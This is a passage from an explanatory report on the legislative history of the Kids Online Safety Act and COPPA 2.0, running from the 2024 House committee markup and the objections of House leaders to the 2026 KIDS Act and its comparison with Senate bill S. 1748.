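Rodgers sympathized with all three but said the one on data brokers needed more work. Pallone withdrew the second and third at her request and told the committee he could not support the bill in its current form.

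### The votes and the reactions

Rodgers took two voice votes on each bill, first on the substitute and then on the bill as amended, and declared each time that the ayes had it. IAPP reported that members withdrew all of their amendments, but the committee had voted down Obernolte's. Members withdrew the other six. Besides Pallone's three, these were:

- Trahan's proposal to protect researchers and journalists from legal action by platforms when they collect data to study them, which she said earlier versions of KOSA had included;
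- a proposal by Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, to require platforms to work with outside safety software that alerts parents to dangers such as drug dealers;
- a proposal by John James, a Michigan Republican, to have app stores tell apps whether a user is a child, so that each app would not have to check identification itself.

According to IAPP, the two children's bills were the only ones of the 16 to get voice votes rather than recorded votes, which it took as a sign of weakening support. Roll Call reported that Democrats did not ask for a recorded vote on KOSA, even though Pallone and others had said they would not support it. A recorded vote would have shown how divided the committee was, but it would also have put members on record against a children's safety bill seven weeks before an election. Without one, Griffith could not show House leaders a strong majority, and Eshoo's opposition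 was on record only in her speech.

Blackburn and Blumenthal, KOSA's Senate sponsors, called the vote "a positive step" but said there was more work to do (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Statement on House Energy and Commerce Committee’s Passage*, 2024). Markey and Cassidy welcomed the vote on COPPA 2.0 without such a reservation (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Senators Markey and Cassidy Celebrate House Committee Passage of COPPA 2.0*, 2024).

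Advocates for a stronger bill were less pleased. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said in the law firm's *Parents Speak Out Against KOSA After Big Tech Guts Bill* (2024) that the House had "gutted" many of the Senate's protections. Design It For Us, a coalition of people aged 16 to about 25, wanted the House to strengthen the duty of care before a floor vote. Its co-chair, Zamaan Qureshi, would not tell Roll Call whether Rodgers or Bilirakis had promised to do so.

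## House leaders' objections, the bill's end and its return without a duty of care

House Republican leaders objected to KOSA before the Energy and Commerce Committee rewrote it. In August 2024, a leadership aide told The Hill that the bill "cannot be brought in its current form". The aide said it could lead to censorship of conservative speech, "such as pro-life views", was almost certainly unconstitutional, and gave sweeping new authority to "unelected bureaucrats at the FTC". These objections barely changed over the next four months.

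Speaker Johnson had sounded more encouraging. In July he told CNBC that some of the reforms were overdue, though he wanted to look at the details. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son David died by suicide after months of cyberbullying, said she asked Johnson at a fundraiser in April to commit to passing KOSA that year, and he answered, "Oh, yes, you know, we're going to advance KOSA." Her account comes from a Louisiana Illuminator article that AlterNet republished as *New legislation pits Speaker Mike Johnson against some very powerful Republicans*.

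On the day of the markup, Scalise told The Washington Times (2024) that there was "still more work to be done". He ruled out a floor vote before the November 5 election and would not predict whether the House would vote after it. He wanted a narrower bill because "you don't want to give more ability to the Biden administration to censor conservatives". Biden had only four months left in office, so the objection made more sense if it was about a Democratic successor.

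The substitute was meant to address such concerns, but it fell far short of what Johnson and Scalise wanted, according to Punchbowl News' *Details of kids online safety bill are ‘very problematic,’ Johnson says*. It also nearly drove House Democrats away from the bill. Advocates thought Scalise was firmly opposed but Johnson might be persuaded, and some followed Johnson to Louisiana in October to lobby him. But he told Punchbowl that month, "I love the principle, but the details of that are very problematic."

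### The December revision

In the election, Republicans won the White House and the Senate and kept the House, which gave their leaders a reason to wait. Axios reported that they planned "a new, more responsible approach" in the next Congress.

On December 3, six senators, three from each party, wrote to Johnson and Scalise to ask for a floor vote. Cantwell and Cruz (2024), the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, signed the letter with the main sponsors of KOSA and COPPA 2.0. The senators described the harms of social media and cited the Senate's 91–3 vote, but did not address the House leaders' concerns about speech.

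Four days later, Blackburn and Blumenthal released a revised KOSA that did. They had negotiated it with X, the social media company owned by Elon Musk, and its chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. The Washington Times described these changes:

- The bill now stated that it would not censor, limit or remove content from the internet, and that nobody could use it to penalize users for their viewpoints.
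- Neither the FTC nor state attorneys general could sue over content or speech.
- Anxiety and depressive disorders counted as harms only if they had "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable symptoms" and were related to compulsive usage.
- Platforms got more guidance on what the duty of care required, and enforcers got more on how to judge whether a platform had met it.

The new condition on anxiety and depression would have narrowed the duty in some cases. If a girl used an app for only 20 minutes a day but became depressed after it showed her hundreds of pictures of thinner classmates, the original Senate text could have covered her depression. The revision probably would not have, because her use was not compulsive. The revised duty was still broader than the one in the House substitute, which covered emotional disturbance only when it resulted from the promotion of dangerous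 acts.

The limit on lawsuits seems to go further than the substitute's clause on viewpoint, but it also made the duty harder to enforce. If the FTC sued a company over what its app recommended, the company could now argue that the suit was really about content.

The revision won endorsements from Musk, by then a close adviser to President-elect Donald Trump, Donald Trump Jr. and Arkansas Governor Sarah Sanders. Blackburn and Blumenthal said the changes should end the "false narrative" that officials would use the bill to censor Americans. But the revised bill kept the duty of care and the FTC's power to enforce it. Axios had reported that House leaders opposed both.

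### The last weeks of the 118th Congress

Johnson responded two days after the revision came out. In a December 9 statement published by Axios, he said that House Republicans looked forward to working with the Trump administration "to get the right bill into law". At a press conference the next day, he said there was still concern that KOSA might lead to "further censorship by the government" of conservative voices. He was "very optimistic" about passing something early in 2025, Fox News reported. Cantwell replied that the urgency of protecting children "doesn't change depending on who is in the White House", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Pushes House Republican Leadership to End Blockage of Kids Privacy Legislation*.

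Parents had come to the Capitol that Monday to lobby for the bill. It was Molak's 14th visit. Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son Mason died after trying a choking challenge he had seen on YouTube, had made about ten. They hoped Congress would attach KOSA to the spending bill it had to pass before December 21 to avoid a government shutdown. Leaders often add other measures to such a bill because members can't easily vote it down. But Johnson told reporters he did not think KOSA was likely to pass that year, and Congress passed the spending bill without it.

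The Energy and Commerce Committee probably never filed a written report on H.R. 7891, the step that normally follows a committee vote and places a bill on the House calendar. In mid-December, Johnson's spokeswoman, Athina Lawson, still described KOSA as a bill that had been referred to a committee. Advocates complained that leaders had told them "at the last minute" that the bill needed to go through the Education and the Workforce Committee. The House could have passed the bill without either step by suspending its rules, which requires a two-thirds vote. It could also have voted directly on the package the Senate had sent it.

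On January 3, 2025, the 118th Congress ended, and KOSA and COPPA 2.0 lapsed in both their House and Senate versions.

### Why House leaders never held a vote

The best-documented explanation for the bill's stall is the one House leaders gave. Scalise and Johnson both said on the record that they feared censorship of conservatives, and their aides also objected to the FTC's power. They gave much the same reasons before and after both the markup and the election. The version of KOSA that House Republicans advanced in 2025 had no duty of care, which partly supports their account.

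But some facts fit this explanation poorly. After Trump won, Republicans could expect to control the FTC within months, so the risk that it would soon censor conservatives was small. A later Democratic administration could still have used the law, but neither Johnson nor Scalise said publicly what wording would have satisfied them. Advocates told Axios that the leaders had offered no specific changes, but a leadership aide said they had communicated the changes the bill needed. The KIDS Act, which the House passed in 2026, also gave the FTC a good deal of new authority.

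The short calendar explains the bill's stall less well than House leaders' objections do. The House had only 13 voting days scheduled in September, which made a vote before the election difficult. But it met again in November and December, when leaders could have scheduled one.

Disagreement between the chambers and between the parties in the House was a more serious obstacle. Punchbowl reported that further changes to satisfy Republican leaders could have pushed Democrats into open opposition, and Castor had backed the substitute in committee only on the understanding that it would get stronger. A compromise that pleased Scalise might therefore have lost the support of House Democrats and the Senate. That risk does not explain why leaders refused to let members vote on the Senate's version. They said it lacked the support to pass, but a Republican congressional aide told Axios it would pass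 that day if given a vote. The aide's claim was never tested, though the Senate's margin makes it plausible.

The claim that technology companies persuaded the leaders to block KOSA rests mainly on accusation. On December 17, Blackburn and Blumenthal said the "blockade" was about "padding Big Tech's financial bottom line, not principle" and that the House had "sat on its hands at the behest of Mark Zuckerberg", Meta's chief executive. An opinion piece in Salon pointed out that Meta's plan for an AI data center in Louisiana, Johnson's home state, became public a few weeks after he called KOSA's details problematic. Lawson denied any connection, and Molak would not say there was one. The timing is weak evidence because leadership aides had made the same objections in August.

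The evidence that the companies lobbied heavily is better. The Salon piece cites a report by Issue One, a political reform group, which found that the industry had spent more than $51 million on lobbying by October 2024. Meta had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress. But these figures cover every subject the companies lobbied on and do not show that lobbyists changed Johnson's or Scalise's mind. The piece also says that platforms warned the left about harm to LGBTQ+ teenagers and the right about censorship, but civil liberties groups made similar arguments, so leaders could have held these views without hearing them from a lobbyist.

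The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, told senators in August 2026 that parents should guide their children's online habits with the tools they already have. It objected to vague federal mandates that could restrict lawful speech and be costly to follow, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The industry's stated objections concern how KOSA would work and do not address the accusation about 2024.

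The leaders' opposition to the duty of care is probably the main reason there was no vote. Lobbying may have strengthened that opposition, but the public evidence does not show by how much.

### The House drops the duty of care

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in the Senate on May 14, 2025. The bill kept the duty of care, and the leaders of both parties cosponsored it. The House took much longer to act than Johnson had predicted. On December 11, 2025, Bilirakis's subcommittee approved a new House KOSA 13 to 10, with every Democrat present opposed. This version replaced the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address certain harms (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

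Democrats objected to this change and to a broad override of state laws, IAPP reported. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the combination could effectively give technology companies immunity. The override was a large concession to the industry, because the 2024 substitute would have let states give minors stronger protection.

In March 2026 the full committee combined KOSA with other bills in the KIDS Act and approved it on a party-line vote. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who had succeeded Rodgers as chair, then negotiated changes with Pallone. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) reports that their deal let states pass stricter laws, added a version of COPPA 2.0 and tightened KOSA's knowledge standard. The March text applied only if a platform actually knew a user was a minor or willfully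 disregarded the fact, while the June text also covered platforms that should have known.

The deal did not restore the duty of care. Pallone told the House that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could enact their own duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117. The procedure required a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes.

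The Senate sponsors rejected the House's KIDS Act at once, calling it a "pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), released by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved their own bill, S. 1748, by voice vote. Markey, a member of the committee, said afterwards that he feared the Trump administration's FTC could use KOSA against LGBTQ+ young people. Two years earlier, Scalise had feared that a Democratic administration would use KOSA against conservatives.

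### The two provisions of 2026

The table compares the two bills, mainly as the Congressional Research Service describes them.

| | KIDS Act (House) | S. 1748 (Senate committee) |
|---|---|---|
| What platforms must do | Maintain and enforce reasonable policies, practices and procedures to address harms | Exercise reasonable care in any design feature to prevent and mitigate harms |
| Harms on both lists | Severe threats of physical violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, gambling and alcohol; financial harm from deceptive practices | Same |
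| Mental health | Not listed | Eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors; diagnosable anxiety and depressive disorders related to compulsive usage |
| Overuse | Not listed as a harm, but platforms must offer known minors limits on features that encourage compulsive usage | Patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage |
| Who must comply | Platforms mainly for user-generated content | Also online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use |
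| When a platform knows a user is a minor | It knew or should have known | It had actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" |

Both standards depend on what is reasonable, but S. 1748 applies that test to a product's design and the KIDS Act applies it to a company's procedures. Suppose an app bans drug sales and removes dealers' accounts when users report them, but its recommendation system keeps suggesting new dealers to 15-year-olds. Under S. 1748, the FTC could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care in designing that system. Under the KIDS Act, the company could point to its ban and its removals. The FTC might still win, but it would have a harder argument to make, because it would have to show that reasonable procedures also included fixing the recommendations.

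The lists of harms probably matter more. If the same app recommended extreme dieting videos to a girl until she developed an eating disorder, S. 1748 would cover the harm, but the House provision would not. The House bill would still let her opt out of personalized recommendations. Neither list clearly covers choking challenges, which the 2024 House substitute covered as "inherently dangerous acts".

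The House provision is stronger than the 2024 substitute in two respects. It has no revenue or user threshold, so it also covers small social media platforms. State attorneys general could also enforce it, whereas the 2024 substitute let only the FTC enforce the duty of care.

Cantwell argued that the House bill would let social media companies get existing lawsuits against them dismissed. Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) notes that the bill expressly preserves state tort and product liability laws, which makes this unlikely. But the bill states that its required policies do not impose a duty of care, according to EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*. A company could cite that sentence in court as a sign that Congress considered such a duty and rejected it.

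Companies seem to prefer the House version. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that NetChoice called it "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's bill, though it thought both had constitutional problems. This fits what Ruiz argued at the 2024 markup.

The negotiations now also involve AI. The KIDS Act would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human and to provide crisis hotline details. Blackburn has worked with the White House on a package that would include KOSA and override some state AI laws.

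As of August 24, 2026, the KIDS Act was awaiting Senate action and S. 1748 a vote of the full Senate. Blackburn told the Commerce Committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version. Cruz, now the committee's chair, said he would seek a floor vote on the Senate bill and keep negotiating with the House, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both bills will lapse.
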